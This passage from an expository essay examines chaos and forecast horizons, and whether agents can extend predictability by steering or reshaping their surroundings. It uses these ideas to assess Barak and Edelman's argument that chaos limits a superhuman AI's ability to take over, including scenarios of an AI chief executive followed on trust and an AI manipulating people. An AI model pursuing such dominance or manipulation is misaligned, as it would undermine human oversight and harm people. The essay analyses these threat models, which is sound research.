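# Engineering predictability: whether a capable agent can reshape its surroundings to see further ahead

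## Why forecasts run out and what could extend them

The prediction horizon of a system is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline, such as the historical average. It is centuries for eclipses and around ten days for day-to-day weather. If the people, firms or machines that use a forecast can change this horizon by acting on the world, then predictability is partly endogenous, rather than a fixed property that forecasters can only discover.

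Whether an agent can see further ahead by changing its surroundings matters for arguments about superhuman AI. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that a fixed horizon would limit what even an unlimited intellect could foresee. That limit might confine much of AI's advantage over people to the short term. If an agent can extend the horizon by changing its surroundings, the limit is less strict than it appears.

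### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The same starting state always leads to the same future, but nobody knows that state exactly, so detailed forecasts fail after a finite time. Mathematicians and scientists still disagree about the formal definition of chaos, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008). Scientists mostly look for a positive Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow.

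The growth rate is an average, and even strongly chaotic systems have regions where errors shrink for a while. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of an error that grows fourfold, then threefold, then shrinks to a third, then grows fourfold and finally doubles. After five steps it is 32 times its original size, an average of one doubling per step, even though the forecast improved on the third step.

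If E₀ is the error in the starting state, λ the Lyapunov exponent and t the time elapsed, the error grows roughly as

E(t) = E₀ · e^(λt)

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some acceptable maximum, A. Setting E(T) equal to A and taking logarithms gives the horizon T:

T = (1/λ) · ln(A / E₀)

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) gives the horizon in this form. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72).

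The horizon is inversely proportional to the growth rate but depends only logarithmically on the starting error. Halving the growth rate therefore doubles the horizon, while measuring ten times better adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the instruments already were. To double the horizon by measurement alone, a forecaster has to square A/E₀, the ratio of tolerance to starting error. That means measuring 200 times better if the ratio is 200, and a million times better if it is already a million.

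Pinball makes the arithmetic concrete. Heninger (2023) considers an idealised table on which a ball bounces between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. Any uncertainty about the ball's path grows about fivefold at each bounce. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the formula gives these horizons:

| Error at launch | Growth per bounce | Horizon in bounces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 5 | 3.3 |
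| 0.01 mm | 5 | 4.7 |
| width of an atom | 5 | 11.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 2.24 (half the growth rate) | 6.6 |
| width of an atom | 2.24 (half the growth rate) | 23.8 |

Making the launcher a million times more precise extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. The improvement ends there because quantum mechanics rules out aiming much more finely than an atom's width, however intelligent the agent is.

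But the growth factor of 5 depends on the table's geometry. In Heninger's derivation, it is at least twice the gap between the disks divided by their radius. Errors grow more slowly when the disks are closer together or larger, so someone who builds the table can lower the factor, while a player who only watches has to take it as given.

The same holds for a textbook example of chaos, the logistic map, which turns each number x between 0 and 1 into the next by the rule r·x·(1 − x). With r set to 4, the map is chaotic, and Angelidis and colleagues show that each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds only about 3.3 reliable steps. With r set to 2, the same rule carries every starting value between 0 and 1 towards 0.5, and errors die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that models in general show sensitive dependence only at particular parameter values. Changing a parameter in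 an equation is easy, but it is much harder to know whether atmospheres or economies have parameters that anyone can change.

### The weather, where better measurement is running out

Meteorologists have worked successfully for decades to reduce errors in the starting state of their forecasts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the useful range of the best forecasts at about ten days, up from seven some thirty years earlier. They ran sets of ten forecasts on the European weather centre's model, each from a slightly different starting state. When those differences matched the uncertainty in real measurements, the forecasts differed as much as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. Cutting the starting differences to a tenth delayed this to 14 or 15 days. A tenfold improvement, which they thought probably unattainable,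 would therefore add three to five days. Researchers quoted in idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), a science news release, similarly estimated that cutting initial uncertainty by 80 to 90 per cent would add four or five days.

On the simple formula, the next tenfold improvement would buy the same again. The atmosphere appears to be less generous, because very small errors grow faster than larger ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with

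dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The α term is ordinary exponential growth. The β term stands for errors that well up from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, and it keeps pushing even when ε is practically zero, so that a near-perfect start still fails on schedule. When they put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the curve hardly moved, and they reckoned the further gain in hours or even minutes. *Power law error growth* is the usual shorthand for one version of this idea, and *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) derives the general result: if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink, the horizon is strictly finite however good the measurement.

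The two-week figure is less certain than people often assume. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from simulations started on six dates, using models they assumed to be perfect. It applies to the weather at a given moment in the middle latitudes. Features smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in under three days, while slow, large-scale averages may stay predictable for longer than two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted its starting states for dates across 2020 until its forecasts best matched the weather that followed. Error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the longest runs kept a detectable correlation with the real weather for 33 days. At four days, the adjusted states cut error by 62 per cent in GraphCast but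 only 21 per cent in a different model, Pangu-Weather, so some of the adjustment was probably making up for GraphCast's own faults. The result is a reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit for large weather patterns, but the method can't produce real forecasts because it needs the following weeks' weather to find the starting states.

AI weather models also show how much the forecast horizon depends on what one tries to forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the weather by different intervals. The version with 24-hour steps kept useful skill for 9.3 days, while the one with 1-hour steps kept it for only 2.0 days. They argue that coarse training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns the average effect of those motions but not their rapid error growth. The Pangu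 comparison alone is not enough to show this, because taking more steps also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Better evidence comes from a simplified atmosphere with large slow variables and small fast ones. A model trained only on the large variables, at coarse time steps, had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about eight times smaller than the full system's. Models trained without the small variables mostly kept this slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

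Forecasters can therefore lower λ in their model by asking for less detail, which gives them a longer horizon for large patterns but does not make the atmosphere itself any less chaotic. Slow error growth in a model also doesn't prove that real errors grow slowly, because AI models seem to miss part of the physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tested four recent AI models and found that they failed to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

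Beyond the prediction horizon, forecasters rely on statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next June, but the usual June rainfall is a decent guide. Heninger and Johnson point out that this works only where the statistics are stable. In some chaotic systems, they change unpredictably too.

### Four responses to an unpredictable world

Better measurement is one way to extend a short forecast horizon. An agent has at least four others, which act on different parts of the problem.

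Adapting means changing one's own plans as news arrives while leaving the environment as it is. A commuter who hears of a traffic jam and takes another road is adapting. She needs less of a forecast, although the traffic is no easier to predict. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *superintelligence is not omniscience* observed that people treat the weather the same way, by finding ways to handle whatever happens.

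A cyclist steers instead, repeatedly nudging the bicycle to keep it on a chosen path. He could not say where it would be in a minute if he let go of the handlebars, but he stays in his lane by making small, constant corrections. In terms of the formula, each correction reduces the error before it reaches the tolerance, so he needs to see only as far as the next correction. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* describes how two scientists, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun, used tiny, well-timed nudges to keep a three-variable toy model of the atmosphere in one of its two regimes at least 80 per cent of the time. Without the nudges, the model flips between them erratically. This kind of feedback control has demanding conditions, and someone or something must keep measuring and correcting the system for as long as control is needed. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023)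 notes that controlling real weather would mean adjusting the inputs daily.

Reshaping goes further by changing the structure or rules of an environment so that disturbances arise less often or grow more slowly. For example, someone who always hangs their keys on a hook by the door can find them without a theory of where keys end up. *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) argues that an artificial agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities, whereas planning research had assumed that agents exploit the ones they find. On a larger scale, AI Impacts notes that traffic flow could become chaotic and that city planners try to keep it smooth. In the formula, reshaping means lowering λ or reducing the supply of new errors.

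The remaining option is to avoid the unpredictable region. The professional pinball players Heninger describes catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and stay away from the disks where nobody can plan. This makes the game dull, and Heninger guesses that designers release extra balls partly to bring the chaos back. An agent that avoids a chaotic region also gives up whatever it could have gained there.

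The categories overlap at the edges. A thermostat steers a room's temperature minute by minute, but the person who installs it has reshaped the room for years. The distinction still matters because only steering and reshaping make the system's own horizon depend on what agents do. Adapting and avoiding can serve an agent very well while leaving that horizon unchanged.

### What "more predictable" can mean

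"More predictable" can mean that forecast errors are smaller, that forecasts account for a larger share of the variation, or that the forecast horizon is longer. These changes often don't occur together.

Suppose the temperature outside a greenhouse typically strays 8 °C from its average, and tomorrow's forecast is typically off by 2 °C. The share of variation explained is one minus the squared error divided by the squared variation, or 1 − 4/64, about 94 per cent. Inside, heating and vents hold the temperature to within about 1 °C of its average, and the forecast is off by 0.8 °C. The error has more than halved, but the share explained has dropped to 36 per cent because the equipment has removed the large, forecastable swings and left mostly noise.

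The horizon is an even worse measure, because the same change can lengthen or shorten it depending on how it is defined. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) separates a limit relative to a reference model, such as the historical average, from an absolute limit set by a tolerance for error. With a tolerance of 2 °C, the greenhouse has a horizon as long as the heating keeps working, but it has almost none relative to the historical average, which is already so accurate that no forecast can beat it for long. If an agent made its surroundings completely steady, forecasts could add nothing to the average, and the relative limit would show a loss of predictability. Evidence that a law, a dam or a cartel has steadied something must therefore include which limit was used.

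A change to a system can also lengthen the forecast horizon while making short-range forecasts less accurate. Suppose a change halves the growth rate of errors but doubles the error in measuring the starting state. If the tolerance is 200 times the original starting error, the horizon grows from 5.3 to 9.2 of the original Lyapunov times, but forecasts are worse than before for about the first 1.4. Whether the change helps therefore depends on how far ahead someone needs to forecast.

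A fall in forecast error can mislead, because a forecaster can reduce squared error by hedging towards the average. Correlation can mislead too, because it ignores whether the predicted swings are the right size. Vonich and Hakim therefore split the error of their forecasts into missing information and added noise, and separately checked that the forecast weather varied as much as real weather. On their measures, a forecaster who issues the seasonal average every day adds no noise but supplies no information.

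## The view that the world sets the limit

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a thunderstorm or the path of a pinball, however intelligent they are. Some writers on AI argue that companies, wars and elections have similar limits. If so, extra intelligence would help little with the long-range decisions where a superhuman AI might seem most dangerous. The argument is easiest to check for pinball, where anyone can calculate the limit, and gets harder to check the closer the subject is to human affairs.

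### Ceilings on skill

The research group AI Impacts uses "headroom" for the gap between human ability at a task and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Planning a shot among pinball's round disks also has little headroom, but because the task is too hard rather than too easy. After a few bounces, no player of any kind can tell where the ball will be. Heninger and Johnson call this a "low ceiling".

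The fivefold growth of errors on Heninger's pinball table comes from simple geometry. Suppose a ball is heading for a disk of radius R, and its path could be off by a small distance d. Because the disk is round, the error changes the angle of the surface that the ball meets by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this, so two possible paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disk, the paths are at least this far apart:

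d × 2L/R

With L at 5 cm and R at 2 cm, that is 5d.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so after twelve bounces it is about 244 million times larger, or 2.4 cm. Heninger's summary that the error grows "as large as the disks themselves" is a little loose, since the disks are 4 cm wide. But 2.4 cm is slightly more than a disk's radius, which is enough to turn a dead-centre hit into a miss, and a thirteenth bounce would increase the error to 12 cm. Prediction actually fails sooner than this, because glancing hits spread the paths faster and the calculation ignores errors in the ball's velocity.

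Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, more bounces predictable. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre can be improved by that factor only twice before it reaches the atomic limit.

Pinball is relevant to the argument only if people and societies behave like it in some respects. AI Impacts points out that neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time typically under a second. If that chaos affects behaviour, an AI could not simulate someone's brain and test sentences on it to find the perfect one for manipulating them. AI Impacts dismisses on similar grounds stories in which an AI alters one listener's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe. But people are often quite predictable, and nobody knows how much the chaos in neurons affects what a person says or does.

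In a related argument about battles and elections, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that large social systems may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly. That seems likely, but an agent with far from perfect control could still win more often than its rivals.

### The plateau argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the fullest version of the case in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a response to the fear that AI systems with their own aims could overpower humanity. They call a system "chaotic" if small differences at the start matter a great deal later, whether or not it meets a formal definition of chaos.

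Barak and Edelman start their argument with forecast error, which grows as a forecast reaches further ahead and then levels off. Once it levels off, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only limited skill to apply. Skill therefore helps most at middle distances. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions they can answer with simple rules and questions nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

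Suppose one forecaster starts with an error of 1 per cent of the plateau and a better one starts with 0.01 per cent. Both errors grow at the same exponential rate until they reach the plateau.

| Lyapunov times ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 4.6 | 100% | 1% |
| 8 | 100% | 30% |
| 9.2 | 100% | 100% |

The better forecaster's lead grows until it peaks at 4.6 Lyapunov times, then shrinks to nothing by 9.2. Between those two points, the ordinary forecaster is already guessing while the better one still knows something. A plateau among human forecasters therefore doesn't show that no forecaster could do better. In pinball, the width of an atom limits how far ahead any forecaster can predict, but nobody has worked out a comparable limit for an economy.

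Barak and Edelman next apply the pattern to jobs. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, and a programmer can run the code. It may take years to find out whether a chief executive's strategy worked, and people may disagree even then. They conclude that AI would add much more as an engineer than as a chief executive. They accept that an AI might make and carry out long-term plans, but doubt that it would do so much better than people.

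Sorting jobs by horizon this way is rough. A commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists also work on long programmes. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned his outline into a proof.

### Long-term AI against people with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman think it is a mistake to compare a superhuman AI with people as they are today, as stories about AI takeover often do, because people will have powerful AI too. They distinguish short-term AI from long-term AI. Short-term AI has goals with a near end point, such as winning a chess game or choosing shares to hold for a week. Long-term AI pursues its own strategy over years, for example to maximise a company's value over the next decade.

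They grant, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a capable long-term AI, and ask whether it would dominate people who have short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other with AI in every role. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which a human can understand and check against the sales figures. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy justified only by a vast tree of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess, and the board would have to follow it on trust.

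Barak and Edelman expect such strategies to do badly outside board games, because unpredictable events disrupt the planned steps. If a plan has twenty steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of going as foreseen, the whole plan has about a 12 per cent chance. This assumes the planner can't revise the plan along the way.

They also argue that long-term AI is hard to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of a useful learning signal shrinks exponentially with the task's length. But this is an obstacle to building such systems, and developers may overcome it even if the world becomes no more predictable. AI agents already handle much longer tasks than they did in 2022.

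One critic of the essay objected that a human chief executive can read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day, while an AI running Amazon could, by the critic's estimate, take in some 30 million times as much information, including detailed records of what each customer did. Short-term AI could summarise all this for a human, but if the summaries effectively settle each decision, the human adds little and the firm is close to having an AI in charge. Barak replied that the essay does not predict that an AI chief executive would do worse than a human, only that it would not dominate the way chess programs do. He added that people choose leaders partly by how well the leaders seem to share their interests, so an AI would first have to overcome distrust. This argument about trust may well be right, but it is separate from the argument about chaos.

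### What the Swedish test scores show

If long-range decisions reward information processing less, the people who make them might score lower on cognitive tests than people in other demanding jobs. Barak and Edelman find this pattern in Swedish military records, taken from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The army tested about 90 per cent of the men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all at 18 or 19. Cognitive scores ran from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored 5 or more and rated their potential as leaders.

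| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above mean | Leadership score | Earnings in 2011 (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
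| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 513 |

Doctors score well above the heads of the largest firms, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if running a company depended mainly on processing information quickly and accurately, firms would recruit from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

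The averages show that large firms aren't recruiting mainly from that group, since nearly all such men would score 9. But the test gives a 9 to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 4 per cent of men. It doesn't distinguish the very able from the exceptional, so it provides little evidence on whether extra ability stops helping at the top, and an argument about superhuman AI depends on that question.

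The scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied similar Swedish records for 1.3 million men, including 26,000 chief executives. Pay and firm size rose almost in a straight line with the men's cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at 18. Among the heads of large companies, 17 per cent came from the top 4 per cent of the population for cognitive ability.

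Other results from the same study support Barak and Edelman's view. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large firms receive. More than a hundred times as many male managers had a better mix of traits than the median head of a large company but did not get such a job during the study's seven years. Chief executives are therefore scarce mostly for reasons other than high test scores at 18.

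Studies conflict on whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that Swedes with extraordinary wages scored no higher in cognitive ability than those who earned half as much. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found that in Finland and Norway ability rises most steeply among the highest earners, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Pay is also a poor measure of how much foresight a job rewards.

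AI Impacts offers another explanation of the Swedish pattern. If a chief executive needs both intelligence and charisma, firms will often accept less of one to get enough of the other. The leadership scores fit this explanation, since the academics average under 6 and the heads of the largest firms average 6.8. Intelligence could then help at every level even though the cleverest people rarely run companies. An AI might not face the same trade-off. In reply to critics, Edelman agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the weakest point in the essay. The Swedish data are compatible with the plateau argument but give it little support.

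### Growth that does not settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed bounds and tend in the long run towards a stationary distribution, a stable set of frequencies such as the usual pattern of June rainfall. Where a system started then no longer matters. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology are nowhere near any upper bound and that their long growth has not yet settled into such a distribution, so long-term planning could still work.

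Compound growth can turn a small, lasting advantage into a large one, even when a firm cannot predict what it will be selling in thirty years. A firm that grows by 5 per cent a year will be 4.3 times its original size by then, while one that grows by 7 per cent will be 7.6 times.

Barak replied by splitting the future into two parts. One is a trend that may keep rising, but a fairly simple rule predicts it about as well as anything can. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. Barak argued that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so the simple part determines most of a forecast's accuracy. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version of this claim and pointed out that the world contains many linked processes, some fast and some slow. A planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do today.

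Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for planning. A simple trend may be the best available forecast of national income in thirty years, but a planner wants to know which actions would change the trend, and extending it doesn't reveal that. Kosoy's objection shows that lasting advantages are possible, but not that a superhuman AI could reliably find them.

Kosoy also doubted that people could rely on short-term AI for their defence, because even a short-term goal can be hard to specify. Barak thought the goal was fairly clear in hacking, since people already catalogue and score security flaws and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy answered that a proof of a program's security is only as good as its assumptions about the hardware, and that biological defences are even harder to verify.

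### Disorder as a given

Heninger, whose pinball table is the clearest example of a fixed limit, doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion. Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger thought it unlikely that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. Good rules of thumb for such systems are also hard to find. On this view, the plateau argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap between people and a superintelligence, but not one close to zero.

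A small lead can also be very valuable in a contest. One critic of the essay gave the example of an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Better measurement may add only a few days to a forecast, but the value of those days depends on how far ahead the other side can forecast.

In all of these calculations, the agent measures and computes better while the system it faces stays the same. Barak and Edelman ask how well someone can predict the consequences of an action, but they do not consider actions meant to make later consequences easier to predict. On the pinball table, for example, halving the gap between the disks to 2.5 cm would cut the growth factor from 5 to 2.5. An atom-sized error would then take about 21 bounces to reach 2 cm, compared with 12 before. That gain of nine bounces is about twice the gain from a thousandfold improvement in measurement.

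The arithmetic of chaos still applies if an agent changes the system's layout, because each rate of error growth has its own horizon. Barak and Edelman's conclusion about AI also requires that either nobody can slow the growth of errors in economies and societies, or a superhuman agent could do so no better than people with short-term AI. They can reasonably defend their conclusion with the second assumption, since a firm with a human chief executive can also sign long contracts or standardise its suppliers' parts.

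They could also reply that changing a society is itself a long-range project, with effects as hard to foresee as those of any other. This is a serious objection to grand redesigns, but a weaker one to changes whose effects show up quickly, because an agent can test those before relying on them. Someone who moves two pinball disks closer together needs to understand the geometry, but doesn't need to know where any particular ball will go.

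## The view that an agent can steer what it cannot foresee

John von Neumann, the mathematician who ran an early computer project at Princeton, hoped to control the weather wherever he could not forecast it. He is usually quoted as saying "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the wording is the physicist Freeman Dyson's, written from memory to describe a talk that von Neumann gave around 1950. Dyson later gave a slightly different version, about stable and unstable "regions" of the atmosphere.

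### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

The later version appears in *Birds and Frogs*, a lecture text of 2009, in which Dyson recalls von Neumann's plan for controlling the weather. Computers would find the unstable regions, and aircraft would release smoke there to absorb sunlight and so warm or cool the air. A small push in the right place would send an unstable region in any direction people wanted. To stop a hurricane, for example, the aircraft would cool a patch of air before it started to rise and form a vortex. Von Neumann thought that powerful enough computers were ten years away and that weather control would be routine in the 1960s.

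Dyson thinks the plan failed because von Neumann did not know about chaos. Where the atmosphere is unstable, it is very often chaotic, and a small push usually moves it into another chaotic motion that is just as hard to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1963, six years after von Neumann died. Dyson had heard the mathematician Mary Cartwright describe the same behaviour in radar amplifiers in 1943, but he never connected it with the weather.

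This is a good objection to pushing the weather only once. It is weaker against an agent that keeps measuring and pushing, as the scientists did in the toy model of the atmosphere that ThatsMaths describes.

Von Neumann's published account is more cautious than the slogan. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, June 1955), he suggested that people might weaken hurricanes and invasions of polar air. He also proposed spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice fields so that they would absorb more sunlight and melt. He thought this would take an investment comparable to that of developing a rail system. The main difficulty, he wrote, was "predicting in detail the effects of any such drastic intervention". Control therefore still required forecasts, but only of a particular action's effects.

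Darkening Arctic ice would be reshaping, because it changes how much of the sun's heat the region keeps, whereas cooling the air under a young hurricane would be steering. But von Neumann wanted better weather, and he did not argue that darkening the ice would make the Arctic's weather easier to forecast.

Weather control made little progress. *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes decades of American cloud-seeding trials that never produced truly convincing results. The US government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification research in the early 1970s, then cut the budget sharply between 1972 and 1975. By then many people objected to weather modification in principle, and someone had shot at a cloud-seeding aircraft.

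One participant explained in 1974 that natural processes were acting at the same time as the seeding, either with it or against it, and that their effects could be impossible to tell apart. This is a serious problem for steering, because someone who can't tell whether the last nudge worked has little basis for choosing the next. The programmes seem to have faced this problem well before chaos became the main obstacle.

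### The dispute over skilled pinball

In an essay on pinball, Heninger revived the argument in a new form, concluding that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics replied that professional players do play consistently well, because they keep the ball on the ramps and flippers, where they can predict it.

One critic asked whether the conclusion would have changed if the limit had been 13 bounces, or 1,200, instead of 12. If not, the calculation has little to do with skill. It gives a limit on how long anyone can predict a ball's path among the disks, but a player's score depends on keeping the ball away from them. By one account, the best players can go for days without losing a ball and stop only when exhausted. Nobody in the exchange gave a source for this, but the argument would hold even if they lasted only a few hours.

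The critic also offered a simpler example. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, one that leads somewhere so chaotic that nobody can predict even the next step, and one that always earns the highest possible reward. The agent will learn to choose the second action every time, and can do so without knowing anything about the chaos. But in this example the predictable action also has the best outcome, so the agent gives up no reward by avoiding the chaos.

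Elsewhere, avoiding chaos can have drawbacks, but they may be smaller than they seem, because many chaotic systems stay within bounds, which Dyson calls "weak chaos". The planets have chaotic orbits, yet they have stayed close to their usual paths for four billion years. New Jersey's weather is chaotic too, but Dyson is confident that the temperature there will never reach 45 °C or fall to −30 °C. Someone designing a heating system for a house there needs to know those bounds, but doesn't need a forecast for a particular day ten years away. Dyson adds that nobody understands why chaos is so often weak, so it would be rash to assume that markets or alliances have similar bounds.

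Heninger's essay describes how professionals avoid the disks, so the two sides agree about how people play but disagree about how much of the world resembles the ramps. Another reply is that arguments from chaos seem to prove too much. If chaos prevented effective planning, it would have prevented people from achieving what they have. To show that a superhuman AI could do little more, one would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth using, and that no agent could get around or alter the chaos that remains.

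Nobody has shown this, and nobody has shown how much useful regularity is left. Barak and Edelman's plateau argument allows for some to remain. It requires only that finding the rest would add little to what people with good short-term AI can do.

### Speed, forecasts and force

The same critic argued that fast control, good forecasts and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. Suppose an agent must keep a ball within 2 cm of a chosen path, and any error grows fivefold each second. Each correction returns the ball to the path, give or take the error in measuring its position.

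| Measurement error | Time between corrections | Error just before the next correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 1 second | 0.5 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 3 seconds | 12.5 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 4 seconds | 62.5 mm (too late) |
| 2.5 mm | 1 second | 12.5 mm |

An agent that corrects the ball every second can keep it as close to its path as one that corrects every three seconds, even with instruments 25 times less accurate. With equally accurate instruments, the faster agent also needs much gentler pushes, because it has to undo only 0.5 mm of drift each time instead of 12.5 mm.

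The critic's main example is the fusion reactor. The hot plasma inside is extremely chaotic and would otherwise escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems can hold it because they react quickly. The critic also describes a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching its opponent through a high-speed camera, so it needs no theory of what the person will choose. Unlike the plasma controller, the robot hand is adapting rather than steering, since it changes only its own move.

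Both critics also cite pendulums that stand upright when shaken fast enough. This can work without any measurement of the pendulum's position. It is closer to reshaping than to steering because, while the shaking lasts, small errors die out instead of growing.

A bolder version of the argument treats sensitivity as an advantage. If a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap somewhere else could prevent one, so the sensitivity that makes a system hard to predict should also make it easy to influence. That may be true, but the agent has to know which flap to make, so it still faces von Neumann's difficulty of predicting what an intervention will do.

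The critic suggests that a system that is extremely sensitive in some places must be insensitive in others, so a controller can concentrate on a few critical points. Many chaotic systems do have calmer regions, but some do not. For example, the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part doubles small errors everywhere, so a controller has no calm region to aim for.

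An agent may also be able to alter the machine. Commenters on the pinball essay suggested adding flippers, dragging the ball around with a magnet, blocking off paths and sticking false numbers over the score. These have quite different effects on how predictable the ball is:

| What the player does | Type of response | Effect on how far ahead the ball is predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ball on the ramps | Avoiding | None among the disks, but the ball is rarely there |
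| Drags the ball along a path with a magnet | Steering | Longer while the player keeps correcting |
| Blocks the paths to the disks | Reshaping | Longer while the barrier stays in place |
| Sticks a false score over the display | Cheating | None |

The critic's proposals for hurricanes also mix steering with reshaping. Breaking up the warm air early or pushing the storm off course would be steering. Changing tax and insurance rules to discourage building on the coast would reshape where people live, helping them avoid the storm. Damage might become smaller and easier to forecast, but the hurricane would be as unpredictable as before.

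These examples are strong evidence that an agent can often control things it can't forecast far ahead, but weaker evidence that greater intelligence would bring much more control. Much of the control comes from fast cameras and strong magnets, which people can use too. One commenter noted that a real robot playing pinball could send only a limited number of commands per second and would aim far less precisely than the width of an atom. Intelligence can't directly remove those limits, although a more capable agent might design better equipment or find better places to use it.

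### What short forecasts can replace

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster during the Second World War. He recalled that some of his colleagues tested their forecasts of the next month's weather and found them no better than chance. When the forecasters asked to stop, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

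In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) study how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can change plans as better forecasts arrive. The critic of the pinball essay cites their model to support the view that control reduces the need for foresight. Millner and Heyen's 2018 working paper gives the full derivation and suggests interpreting the model as a firm deciding how much to produce when future prices are uncertain.

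In each period there is an ideal level of output, θ, which the manager doesn't know exactly. The manager inherits last period's output, X₀, and chooses a new level, X. The cost for the period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X₀)²

The first term is the tracking loss, the penalty for missing the ideal. The second is the cost of adjustment, scaled by α. Both terms use squares, so one large change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. With α at 1, raising output by 10 units at once costs 50, while raising it by one unit in each of ten periods costs 5 in total. A factory can handle a small increase with overtime, but a large one may require new staff, machines and suppliers. Early warning is valuable because it lets the manager spread the change out.

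In every period, the manager receives a new forecast for each future period. A forecast's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, depends on how far ahead it is made. Because the errors are independent, the precisions of successive forecasts for the same date add up. Suppose the manager's initial belief about a date three periods away has a precision of 1, and the forecasts made three, two and one periods ahead have precisions of 1, 2 and 4. By the time the date arrives, the total precision is 8, and the typical error has fallen from 1 to about 0.35.

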